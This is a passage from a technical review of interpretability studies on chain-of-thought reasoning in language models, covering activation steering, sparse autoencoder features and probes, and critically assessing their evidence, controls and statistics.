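| SVAMP (word problems) | 80.67 | 82.33 | 83.33 | 81.00 | 83.67 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.65 | 72.24 | 72.89 | 73.63 | 73.30 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 65.07 | 66.07 | 65.24 | 62.75 | 65.94 |
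| Coin Flip | 68.90 | 90.45 | 76.35 | 96.50 | 70.30 |
| Random Letter | 44.00 | 43.00 | 47.67 | 50.67 | 43.66 |

CoT prompting hardly helped on most of these datasets, probably because the model wrote out steps without being asked. That leaves little improvement for steering to reproduce. In Kurtulush's runs on GSM8K, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored far lower with direct prompting. Giving a chat model only the question therefore differs from direct prompting, because the model can still explain its answer.

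### How much of the gain steering recovers

Coin Flip is the exception, with a large gain from CoT. A typical question has a coin start heads up, names the people who flip it or leave it, and asks whether it is still heads up. If the account is right, moving the hidden states along R_k should produce much of the benefit of the prompt. One can measure this as

share recovered = (accuracy with steering − baseline) / (accuracy with CoT − baseline).

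For zero-shot CoT, this is (76.35 − 68.90) / (90.45 − 68.90), or about 35%. For few-shot CoT, it is (70.30 − 68.90) / (96.50 − 68.90), or about 5%.

The 35% is also the best result among three instructions. With "Let's think about this logically", steering recovered about 21% of the gain. With an instruction to split the problem into steps, steering lowered accuracy from 68.90% to 68.15%, whereas the instruction itself raised it to 89.40%. On the same dataset, Llama-2-7B gained 7.95 points from zero-shot CoT and 0.65 points from steering, or 8% as much.

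Even these shares may be too high. Hu and colleagues chose α by its accuracy on each dataset, and didn't mention using separate questions to choose it. They also didn't test random directions of the same length. Still, the 7.45-point rise on Coin Flip is hard to attribute to chance, since the dataset has 2,000 questions. Steering along this direction can probably help, at least for one model and one instruction.

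A low share counts against the stronger claim that this one direction accounts for most of the benefit, but it doesn't refute the internal-state explanation as a whole. An instruction changes hidden states at many positions and in every layer, and later tokens can attend to it throughout the answer. A single direction in five layers only roughly approximates these effects.

The part that steering recovered is also consistent with the text explanation. The steered models still wrote out solutions, and Hu and colleagues did not report whether these were longer or contained more steps. A change in the last five layers can affect earlier layers only through the written words, so steering may have helped by making the model write more useful text. Removing R_k from a run with a CoT prompt would test whether the direction is necessary, but neither version includes this experiment.

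### Stability across prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that steering is more robust than prompting. They tested the three instructions and summed the absolute differences in accuracy between each pair, so a lower total means more stable results. With three instructions, this total is always twice the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy.

With Llama-3-8B, the total was 33.36 for CoT and 2.58 for steering on GSM8K, and 85.32 for CoT and 2.66 for steering on SVAMP. Both CoT totals are large because the instruction to split the problem into steps cut accuracy to 58.15% on GSM8K and 40.67% on SVAMP. So the choice of instruction can greatly affect CoT accuracy, and steering avoided these drops.

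But steering would also be perfectly stable if it had no effect. In most of these tests, accuracy with steering stayed close to accuracy with the question alone, which has no instruction to vary. Steering had its largest effect on Coin Flip with Llama-3-8B, and there it was less stable than CoT, with a total of 16.40 against 13.80 for CoT.

For few-shot prompts, the paper compared two orders of the same examples. Some of the totals in its summary don't match the accuracies they are based on. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA with CoT, the two orders gave 62.75% and 67.47%, a difference of 4.72 points, but the summary lists 0.26.

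Details of the set-up can also affect scores more than steering does. Few-shot CoT on Coin Flip with Llama-3-8B scored 77.02% in the June version and 96.50% in the October version, a larger change than steering produced in either version.

### Marking errors in a solution

The evidence that the score can locate reasoning errors comes from a few examples. In June, Hu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a problem about two trains that each travel 80 miles west and then 150 miles north. The model was supposed to calculate how far each train goes, but it calculated the total for both. The method marked part of this solution in red. In October, the same model confused hours and minutes in another problem, and the score fell below zero at the words for those units.

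These examples don't show how reliable the method is. Hu and colleagues did not measure how many errors the score misses or how many correct tokens it marks. The threshold also changed from 3.5 in June to 10 in October, and a higher threshold marks more tokens, all else equal.

The way they obtained the direction gives another reason for doubt. They found R_k at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, by comparing two ways of asking, and they never compared correct solutions with incorrect ones. A low projection in the middle of a solution could mean that the text no longer resembles the start of a step-by-step answer. A correct unit or a closing remark might lower the projection just as a mistake would.

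Another example suggests that the concept can differ between CoT prompts. In a coin problem from the June version, Llama-3-8B with few-shot CoT stated a correct fact and then made a mistake. Steering with the direction from few-shot prompts reinforced the mistake, while steering with the direction from zero-shot prompts corrected it. Hu and colleagues' interpretation is that the examples gave the model a stereotype. If so, the few-shot direction contains some of the examples' content as well as a general tendency to reason.

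### Movement from one step to the next

Neither version tests the movement between representation spaces, which is the most distinctive part of the Hopfieldian view. The method computes the difference between two states at one moment and doesn't track the states as the model writes. Hu and colleagues leave attractors and the state space to future work.

A study from July 2026 does follow hidden states across a solution, though it wasn't designed to test the Hopfieldian account. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four base models with versions that had further training in reasoning. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and both versions of each wrote out their steps. For every sentence of a solution, they took the hidden state at the last token in one layer and compressed it into a shorter vector,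 z. They then fitted a model in which the solution is always in one of a few discrete states, s:

z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise.

Each state has its own matrix A and vector b, which predict the next sentence's vector from the current one. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. One state might cover calculation and another checking.

Several states predicted the next vector better than a single linear rule. The advantage disappeared when Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences before fitting, so the order of the steps matters. The states also partly matched recognisable kinds of sentence. In the smallest reasoning model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work, as labelled by another language model.

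After reasoning training, the transition probabilities moved further from random switching in all four pairs. The states did not always last longer, despite the paper's title. The probability that a sentence stays in the same state as the previous one rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B, but went from 0.78 to 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 14B. That comparison let the number of states differ between models. Another comparison used five states for each model and only GSM8K problems that both versions solved. There, the 14B model's average stretch in one state grew from 2.86 to 8.65 sentences. Because both versions solved these problems, the reasoning model's higher accuracy can't explain this difference.

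To test whether the dynamics affect answers, Harrasse and colleagues nudged two base models every 20 tokens towards the reasoning model's most probable next state. They tested each model on problems it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. In eight new attempts with the nudges, the 1.5B model solved 60% of such problems from GSM8K at least once, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 46%.

The baseline in this test is zero because of how Harrasse and colleagues selected the problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of at least one success in eight more attempts. Some of the apparent gain could therefore be luck. They report no results for new attempts without nudges or for nudges in a random direction. They applied the nudges in a layer at or near the end of the network, so any effect on later sentences probably came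 through the words the model chose.

The study describes how the hidden states move, which the 2024 account did not. From one sentence to the next, they follow a pattern that depends on order and has several distinct modes. But the study doesn't explain why a CoT prompt helps, because it compares models with different training, not the same model with and without the prompt. It also can't separate patterns in the hidden states from patterns in the text, since a sentence that checks a result will naturally leave a different hidden state from one that calculates it.

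It doesn't establish attractors either. A solution can remain in one state for eight sentences without its vectors converging on anything. In the fitted equation, an attractor would be a point z* that a state's rule leaves unchanged apart from the noise, so that z* = A_s z* + b_s. Nearby points approach it if every eigenvalue of A_s has a magnitude below 1. Harrasse and colleagues estimated these matrices but did not report whether they meet this condition. A more direct test would be to push a model's hidden states off course mid-solution and see whether they return, with and without a CoT prompt.

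## One internal feature that starts step-by-step reasoning

In 2026, researchers steered six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with SAE features, which is a narrower intervention than steering with the direction Hu and colleagues used. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems without explanation, and amplified one feature while the model produced the first token of its reply. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3%.

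### Finding the feature and adding it once

To find candidates, the researchers took 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and wrote two prompts for each. They asked for the answer without explanations in one, and in the other asked the model to think step by step in three stages: analysing the information, deducing intermediate conclusions and finalising the answer. They measured every SAE feature at the first generated token and ranked the features by how much more active they were with the CoT prompt.

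In Llama 3.1 8B they chose feature 8629 in layer 19 of 32. They then went back to the direct prompt and changed that layer's hidden state at the first generated token:

h′ = h + αd.

Here d is the feature's direction and α, the strength, is 15. This adds 15 units of the feature to whatever the model's hidden state already contained. The researchers did not intervene from the second token on. They used one feature for Llama 3.3 70B, five at once for each Qwen model, and ten at once for each Gemma model.

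Because the direct prompt forbids explanations, it leaves steering a much larger gap to close than the plain questions that Hu and colleagues used.

### How much of the gain returns

With the CoT prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.3% on GSM8K. Steering therefore produced 48.8 of the 54.8 points that CoT adds, or 89%. The researchers also tested one task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult problems. The task is to work out the order of three objects from a few clues. Llama scored 50.8% with the direct prompt, 61.6% with steering and 77.2% with CoT, so steering recovered only 41% of the gain.

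For three of the models, the researchers compared SAE steering with adding an ordinary steering vector at the same layer and token. This vector is the average hidden state at the end of the CoT prompts minus the average for the direct prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Direct prompt | Averaged direction | SAE features |
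|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 24.5 (17) | 68.4 (88) | 73.3 (83) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH task | 50.8 (3) | 56.0 (3) | 61.6 (53) |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 34.5 (32) | 34.6 (32) | 60.0 (141) |
| Qwen3 4B, BBH task | 83.2 (13) | 83.6 (13) | 88.4 (74) |
| Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K | 8.4 (6) | 16.2 (46) | 74.0 (243) |
| Gemma 3 4B, BBH task | 59.6 (5) | 59.6 (5) | 65.6 (191) |

For Llama on GSM8K, the averaged direction produced 80% of the gain from CoT, nearly as much as the feature did, so it isn't clear that isolating one feature matters much in that case. Everywhere else the averaged direction did little or nothing. The researchers suspect that it mostly captures how the two prompts differ on GSM8K, since they computed it from that dataset. But they also found the SAE features on GSM8K, and those helped on the BBH task too.

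When the researchers steered Llama ten times with randomly chosen features from the same layer, they didn't get the same effect as with feature 8629. The model averaged 26.1% on GSM8K and wrote 29 tokens per answer. This suggests that feature 8629's effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model's activations.

### Starting the steps and carrying them out

The token counts in the table show that steering made the models do CoT despite the prompt. Llama wrote 83 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 17, and Gemma wrote 243 instead of 6. With few exceptions, accuracy clearly improved only in rows where the model also wrote more. Steering made Qwen do CoT even though the prompt contained a marker that normally turns off its reasoning mode.

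In one example, Llama's most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12, which begin an answer. With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", a common first word of a worked solution. The model could then have continued as it would after any text that starts this way.

These experiments are good evidence that an internal state can explain why a model starts to write steps. They provide little evidence about whether it also explains why the steps improve the answer, because a steered run contains new text and extra computation, just like an ordinary CoT run. Either the text or the computation could still explain the improvement.

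It is also uncertain how the feature leads to step-by-step reasoning. Steering at layer 19 changes the first word, but it also changes the hidden states in the layers above, which later tokens can attend to. To separate these effects, one could make the unsteered model begin with "Let" and see whether it also reaches about 73%, or steer the model but force it to begin with its original first token. The researchers report neither test.

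The researchers varied when they steered the model. Steering a single feature lost most of its effect when applied after the first token, and accuracy was soon near the unsteered level. Steering ten features together lost its effect more gradually and led to longer solutions. The researchers conclude that one feature can trigger reasoning early on, but several are needed to sustain it. The effect also declines because a model that has already written "$16" is less likely to work through the problem.

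Testing whether the feature improves unwritten reasoning would require steering the model while preventing it from writing steps. The closest result in the table is for Llama on the BBH task with the averaged direction. Llama wrote three tokens with or without steering, and its accuracy was 5.2 points higher with steering. If the researchers used all 250 questions of that task, the gain is 13 questions, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

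The researchers first presented this result as a latent mode of computation that goes beyond CoT. The current version concludes more narrowly that CoT prompting activates features that trigger reasoning, and that an experimenter can also trigger reasoning by activating those features directly inside the model. This narrower conclusion fits the token counts better.

### Other prompts and imitation steps

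To test whether feature 8629 detected only the phrase "step by step", the researchers tried prompts that told the model to think carefully, to explain how it got the answer, or to solve the problem carefully. All of them activated the feature, some more strongly than the original CoT prompt, and accuracy was similar.

The researchers also prompted the model to imitate CoT by restating the problem in a step-by-step format, using words like "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but doing no calculation, before answering. This activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did. They take this to mean that the feature is linked to reasoning computation and not to the format or length of the text.

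The result is evidence against the feature representing step-like formatting, but the imitation prompt also explicitly forbids intermediate reasoning, and the feature may be responding to that instruction. The feature is most active in the first few tokens, before the model has calculated much, so it seems more likely to signal the kind of reply that is coming than to be part of the calculation. Other work has found that many features identified by such contrasts respond to typical wording.

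The researchers also measured the feature without steering, taking its highest activation in the first 20 tokens of answers to 200 GSM8K problems. The mean was 0.10 with CoT and 0.01 with the direct prompt. The correlation between activation and type of prompt was 0.14, so the type of prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation in activation. With CoT, the standard deviation was four times the mean, so the feature was probably strongly active in only a small share of the answers. If these activations are on the same scale as α, steering added about 150 times the mean activation with CoT.

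Strongly activating the feature is enough to start chain-of-thought reasoning, but the prompt often seems to start it when the feature is barely active. The prompt presumably has other ways to start it, perhaps through a combination of features. The feature's activation also didn't predict whether an answer was correct under either prompt, as one would expect if the feature only starts the reasoning.

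The top-ranked features depend on the dataset used to find them. The researchers repeated the search on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the BBH task. Any two datasets shared only four to eleven of their top 25 features. Features found on GPQA still improved accuracy on GSM8K and the BBH task, but not on GPQA itself, where steering and CoT both helped most models little or not at all.

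### Removing the features during CoT

To test whether CoT needs such features, the researchers gave Qwen3 4B a CoT prompt and suppressed the top 25 features in layer 29, both while it read the prompt and while it wrote. In the notation used for SAEs earlier, they changed each hidden state to

h′ = h − β · (sum of aᵢdᵢ over those of the 25 features with aᵢ > 0),

where β sets the strength.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with CoT | With features suppressed | Tokens with CoT | Tokens with features suppressed |
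|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.1% | 12.1% | 421 | 479 |
| BBH task | 98.8% | 62.8% | 458 | 401 |
| GPQA | 18.8% | 21.7% | 510 | 476 |

The model wrote about as much as before, but its answers got much worse on two of the three benchmarks. This is evidence against the simplest version of the computation explanation, in which only the number of tokens matters.

Suppressing the features gives weaker evidence about the trigger. If the 25 features only started CoT, suppressing them should have returned the model to roughly its scores when answering directly, which were 34.5% on GSM8K and 83.2% on the BBH task. It scored far lower on both. Either some of these features take part in the reasoning itself, or subtracting 25 features at every token damages the model more generally. Suppressing 25 random features would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report a random control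 only for steering.

On GPQA, the model scored 18.8% with CoT, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its answers averaged 510 tokens, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a 512-token limit before the model stated its choice. A version of Llama 8B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 3,573 tokens on the same questions and scored 42.9%.

If there was such a limit, it affects the other comparisons too. Qwen's CoT answers on GSM8K averaged 421 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit as well. Steered Qwen scored 60.0% on GSM8K, almost the same as CoT, but the scores may be this close partly because the limit lowered the CoT score. Suppression made the GSM8K answers longer, so unfinished answers could also explain some of the fall to 12.1%. On the BBH task, suppression made answers shorter, so cut-off answers are unlikely to explain the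 drop there.

Steering also worked on the R1-trained model, which was allowed longer outputs. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 74.8%, compared with 77.4% for CoT, and used 651 tokens compared with 694. On GPQA, where this model did benefit from CoT, steering raised accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4% and lengthened answers from 105 tokens to 3,742, slightly longer than with CoT.

### Steering a solution already under way

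A long solution involves many later choices of strategy, such as whether to check a result or go back to an earlier step. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that control five such strategies in two reasoning models. They object to choosing features by a difference in activation, the method that led to feature 8629, because a highly active feature may have no useful effect on the output.

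For each strategy, Fang and colleagues listed typical keywords and kept the few dozen features, out of 65,536, that most raised the probability of those keywords. They then steered with each remaining feature on 50 partly finished solutions and kept the one that most often produced the strategy. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, steering made the intended strategy more evident in 76% of cases, according to a vote by three language models. The rate was 62% for vectors made from contrasting examples and 41% for directly raising the scores of the keywords. They also improved accuracy by 7 points by redirecting solutions that had gone wrong.

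They added the feature in the last layer at every token, for up to 512 tokens. Almost all of its effect on the rest of the solution must therefore come through the words the model writes, as with the late-layer steering by Hu and colleagues.

### What reasoning training adds

A model that has only learned to predict text may already be able to carry out each kind of reasoning step, and reasoning training may teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of models. Each pair has a base model, without reasoning training, and a thinking model made from it. Four of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning (RL), four by distillation (imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1), and the ninth, QwQ-32B, by both.

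The researchers first sorted the thinking model's sentences into categories. They averaged the hidden states across each sentence and trained a very small SAE on the averages. The versions they used had only 5 to 15 features, each representing a category of reasoning step. A language model labeled each category. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person.

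They then looked for a way to produce each category in the base model. They ran the thinking model's solutions through the base model and marked the tokens where it would have predicted something else. For each category c they learned a vector v_c that made the thinking model's token more likely at those places:

h′ = h + αv_c,

applied a little over a third of the way up the layers. A small network set α for each token.

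In the last stage, the base model solved new problems with the thinking model running alongside. Suppose the base model has just written "3 + 6 = 10" and is about to state its answer, while the thinking model would write "Wait" next. Because their next tokens differ, the thinking model's SAE selects a category, such as checking a result, and the base model continues with that category's vector added, writing the check itself. When the next tokens match, no vector is added.

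Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid model. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the thinking model the hybrid closed. The clearest comparison is between three thinking models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the base, hybrid and thinking models, in that order.

| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
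|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 | 22.7% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, though this seems to include QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also changes the steps. A plausible reason is that RL rewards a model for solutions it has produced itself, whereas distillation makes it copy another model, which may reason in ways that are new to it.

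The average was 76%, but on the two sets of harder mathematics problems, the hybrids for small models closed more of the gap than those for large models. The hybrids for the 0.5B and 1.5B models closed at least 83% of it, while those for the 7B and 32B models closed only about half. This account therefore leaves out much of what the larger models learned from RL.

Venhoff and colleagues tested the method's components on two of the RL pairs, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also hurt performance in the 1.5B model, but still closed 28% of the gap in the 32B model. So the vectors, the choice of category and the timing all contribute.

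They argue that a few vectors, applied occasionally, can't carry enough information to reveal the answers. That is probably right, but the thinking model also marks every place where the base model is about to depart from what a better solver would write, and finding those places may be much of the difficulty of a problem. The hybrid shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps once a better-informed model has chosen them, but it doesn't show that learning when to take each step is the easy part.

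The thinking model's guidance also continues through the whole solution, unlike the single push at the first token. The base models in these pairs could already write out solutions, so the gap between them and the thinking models differs from the gap between direct prompting and CoT. Recovery was around 20% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and close to zero for the two smallest. Venhoff and colleagues note that these low figures may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors. They suspect that a larger base model can already carry out more of the steps its teacher uses.

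## Whether the features track reasoning or its typical wording

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't. But the texts with reasoning also tend to use words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let" more often, so a feature that separates the two sets may detect only those words. If so, steering with that feature may help only by making the model write those words.

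We can test whether the features track reasoning or its typical wording because each can occur without the other. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the examples "x is positive but less than 1", which contains "but" without revising anything, and "This result violates the constraint", which revises an earlier step without any of the usual words for doing so.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

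Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested SAE features from six open models. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text without reasoning that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
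- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic.

Comparing activations on two sets of texts checks only the first of these. In the apple problem, a feature that tracks reasoning should be about as active on "First, I need to subtract 20 from 23" as on "23 less 20 leaves 3".

### Why a sparsity penalty can keep the cue

Researchers train an SAE to reconstruct hidden states accurately while penalising it for using many features. Ma and colleagues argue that this penalty favours features for stable cues. In their simplified case, the hidden state for a piece of reasoning has two parts. One represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and always points in the same direction. The other varies from text to text, because people and models can phrase and order the same reasoning in many ways.

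Suppose the SAE has one feature for each direction, and the hidden state contains an amount x of that direction. The SAE then chooses the activation a that minimises

(x − a)² + λ|a|,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is to move x towards zero by λ/2, and to set a to zero if x is smaller than that.

With λ = 2, the SAE subtracts 1 from every amount and sets any negative result to zero. A cue with x = 3 therefore keeps an activation of 2. If the varied part is just as large overall but spread over 100 directions, with 0.3 in each (100 × 0.3² = 3²), all 100 of its activations become zero. If it filled only four directions, with 1.5 in each, the SAE would keep 0.5 in all four. So the penalty removes the varied content because it is spread thinly, however important it is to the model.

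This argument assumes that the cue is the only stable part. If a model also represented "working through a problem" along one fixed direction, the penalty would preserve that direction too. Real SAEs also have several times more features than a hidden state has dimensions, so they can learn features for combinations that recur. Ma and colleagues use the analysis to motivate their experiments, which test what real features respond to.

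### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues worked with 22 configurations, most of which combine a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. One set, s1K, has detailed solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the other, General Inquiry, has reasoned answers to questions from many fields. For each configuration, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 general texts, mostly from the web, using at most 64 tokens of each. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and generally kept the top 100 as candidates.

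For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few into general texts. They usually added three tokens, at the beginning or scattered through the text, and also tried short phrases. They tried eight ways of inserting them and counted only the one with the largest effect.

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active by at least d = 0.2. With the other eight configurations included, which used three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the range was 43% to 96%. But 0.2 is a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. The table shows what percentage of candidates had at least a medium effect (0.5 or more) and what percentage had a negligible one, for one layer of each model.

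| Model (layer) | s1K, medium or large | s1K, negligible | General Inquiry, medium or large | General Inquiry, negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (22) | 29 | 55 | 41 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B (22) | 72 | 10 | 60 | 22 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 solutions (19) | 58 | 23 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (16) | 55 | 17 | 43 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B (21) | 17 | 54 | 10 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 2B (13) | 20 | 44 | 8 | 57 |

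Wording clearly activates many candidate features in Gemma 3 4B, but far fewer in the Gemma 2 models. Inserted words don't always activate a feature as much as real reasoning does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the median activation for s1K candidates was 26 on general text, 69 with the inserted words and 144 on reasoning, so the inserted words produced a little over a third of the increase. The mean activations are much closer, at 550 with inserted words and 558 on reasoning, but a few very active features probably dominate the means.

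### Searching for counterexamples

A feature that doesn't respond to single words might still respond to a longer pattern of phrasing. To test this, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the remaining features from each main configuration, 248 in total. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the texts and tokens that activated each feature most, and had it propose what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts to avoid the pattern.

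A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as one if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Another 117 features from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models failed. One feature in Gemma 3 4B, for example, detected the phrase "First, I need to" and was strongly active on "First, I need to remove the core of the apple", which begins a description of slicing fruit. Another feature was strongly active on a first-person solution about dividing 17 sweets between two children, but almost inactive on a paraphrase with the same calculation, "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind".

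A determined search might find counterexamples to almost any single feature. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes. Ma and colleagues don't report running the same search on a feature with stronger support, such as the Texas feature in the Dallas experiment, so we don't know how often a good feature would fail. But the searches were usually short. Of the 153 features for which they report the number of rounds, three quarters needed no more than two, with five attempts of each kind per round.

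Some of the counterexamples are also questionable. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning describes working out whether a car's tyres need air, which many people would call reasoning. One paraphrase turned a plan for answering a question about AI ethics into a claim about biased data, so it lost the steps as well as the wording.

The criteria are strict because they require a single feature to track reasoning and nothing else. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features. Their results don't rule out either possibility.

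Ma and colleagues' choice of candidates also made confounds likely, because solutions to mathematics problems differ from general web text in subject and style as well as in reasoning. Feature 8629, which starts step-by-step answers, came from a closer comparison between two prompts for the same questions. Ma and colleagues did not test it, since they used another layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier test with differently worded CoT prompts doesn't show whether this feature tracks reasoning or its typical wording, because it varied the prompt and not the solution.

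### Other kinds of sparse autoencoder

At least part of the dependence on cue words may come from the type of SAE and not from the language model. Most SAEs encode one token at a time, which makes it easy for a feature to depend on a single word. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested SAEs that encode longer chunks of text. After words such as "wait" were removed from passages in which someone changes course, a feature from one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

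A feature that doesn't depend on particular words can still track something superficial. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that were active in at least four of six languages. The most consistent ones marked the punctuation before a final answer, the verb that introduces it ("is" in English, "ist" in German) or the beginning of a step. These features would still be active if the solution were translated, but they track its layout rather than how to solve the problem.

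### Why steering worked in one study and not in another

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three highest-ranked features from s1K. On AIME, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with the first feature and 10.0% with the second, and did not change with the third. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively. Steering with feature 8629, by contrast, had recovered most of the gain from CoT on GSM8K, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

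| | Feature 8629 | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison used to choose features | Same questions with a CoT prompt and a direct prompt | Written reasoning and general text |
| Where they measured activation | First generated token | Most active token in each text |
| Prompt during steering | Answer without explanation | CoT prompt with one solved example |
| When they steered | First generated token only | Apparently at every token |
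| Strength | 15 units of the feature | Twice the feature's maximum on reasoning text |
| Main tasks | School word problems and an ordering task | Competition mathematics and graduate-level science |

The prompt is probably the most important difference between the studies. Gemma 3 12B already had a CoT prompt, so a feature like 8629, which makes a model start writing out steps, could add little. The tasks matter too, since steering also had little effect on GPQA in the other study.

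Accuracy may have fallen because pushing a feature to twice its maximum throughout an answer disrupted the writing. Ma and colleagues describe their results as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% on GPQA is far below chance, which suggests that many answers were unusable. They don't report how long the steered answers were or any results from steering random features.

Steering can also help models that already write out their steps. Fang and colleagues found this with features chosen for the keywords they promote. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) chose features active on vocabulary typical of reasoning. Amplifying them improved benchmark performance by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer.

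Both methods use typical wording to select features, so a feature can be useful for steering without meeting the three criteria. If a feature makes a model write "wait", the model may go on to check its work because a check often follows that word in its training data. The improvement would then come from having written the word. Steering results, whether successful or poor like Gemma's, therefore don't show whether a feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues likewise don't treat steering performance as a reliable test.

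### Operations within a written solution

The three criteria apply to single features, but the hidden state as a whole could still contain information about reasoning. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for it. They compared different parts of written solutions with each other, so the probes couldn't tell the parts apart by the general style of step-by-step writing. The probes could still have relied on the words typical of each kind of step.

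Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B solved mathematics problems and answered questions about theorems. GPT-5 divided their solutions into short spans and labelled each span with one of eight operations based on George Pólya's 1945 book about problem solving. Decomposition, for example, breaks a problem into smaller ones, and deduction draws a conclusion from known facts. In the apple problem, "23 − 20 = 3" would be labelled arithmetic computation. GPT-5's label matched the majority label from human annotators for 64 of 84 sampled spans.

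For each operation, Jeong and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the spans with that label and subtracted the average for all other spans. They scored new spans by how far their hidden states extend along the resulting direction. Before averaging, they compressed the hidden states to the seven dimensions that best separate the labels, but skipping this step changed the scores little.

They measured success by the probability that a random span with the operation scores higher than a random span without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Spans with and without an operation were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers. For Qwen3 8B, using the average hidden state of each span in layers 10–30, this probability was 0.98 for decomposition and 0.93 for deduction.

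To find out how much of this comes from wording, they trained classifiers on the words in each span. They trained others on the span's position in the solution, because some operations usually come early or late. The table gives the mean score across the eight operations.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
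| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The words alone identify most operations fairly well, and the hidden states add 0.04 to 0.10. For decomposition, which has many stock phrases, the words did slightly better than the hidden states on a second measure. The comparison also favours the hidden states, because they can contain information from all the earlier text, while the word classifiers were given only the span. A word classifier that also used the earlier sentences might narrow the gap.

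### Controls for vocabulary

Jeong and colleagues also tested the original probes on spans containing words typical of a different operation. The probes still scored 0.919 for Qwen3 8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5 7B. On spans made up mostly of digits and mathematical symbols, the mean score was 0.917. That test had only 49 spans, and arithmetic was the hardest operation to identify, at 0.816.

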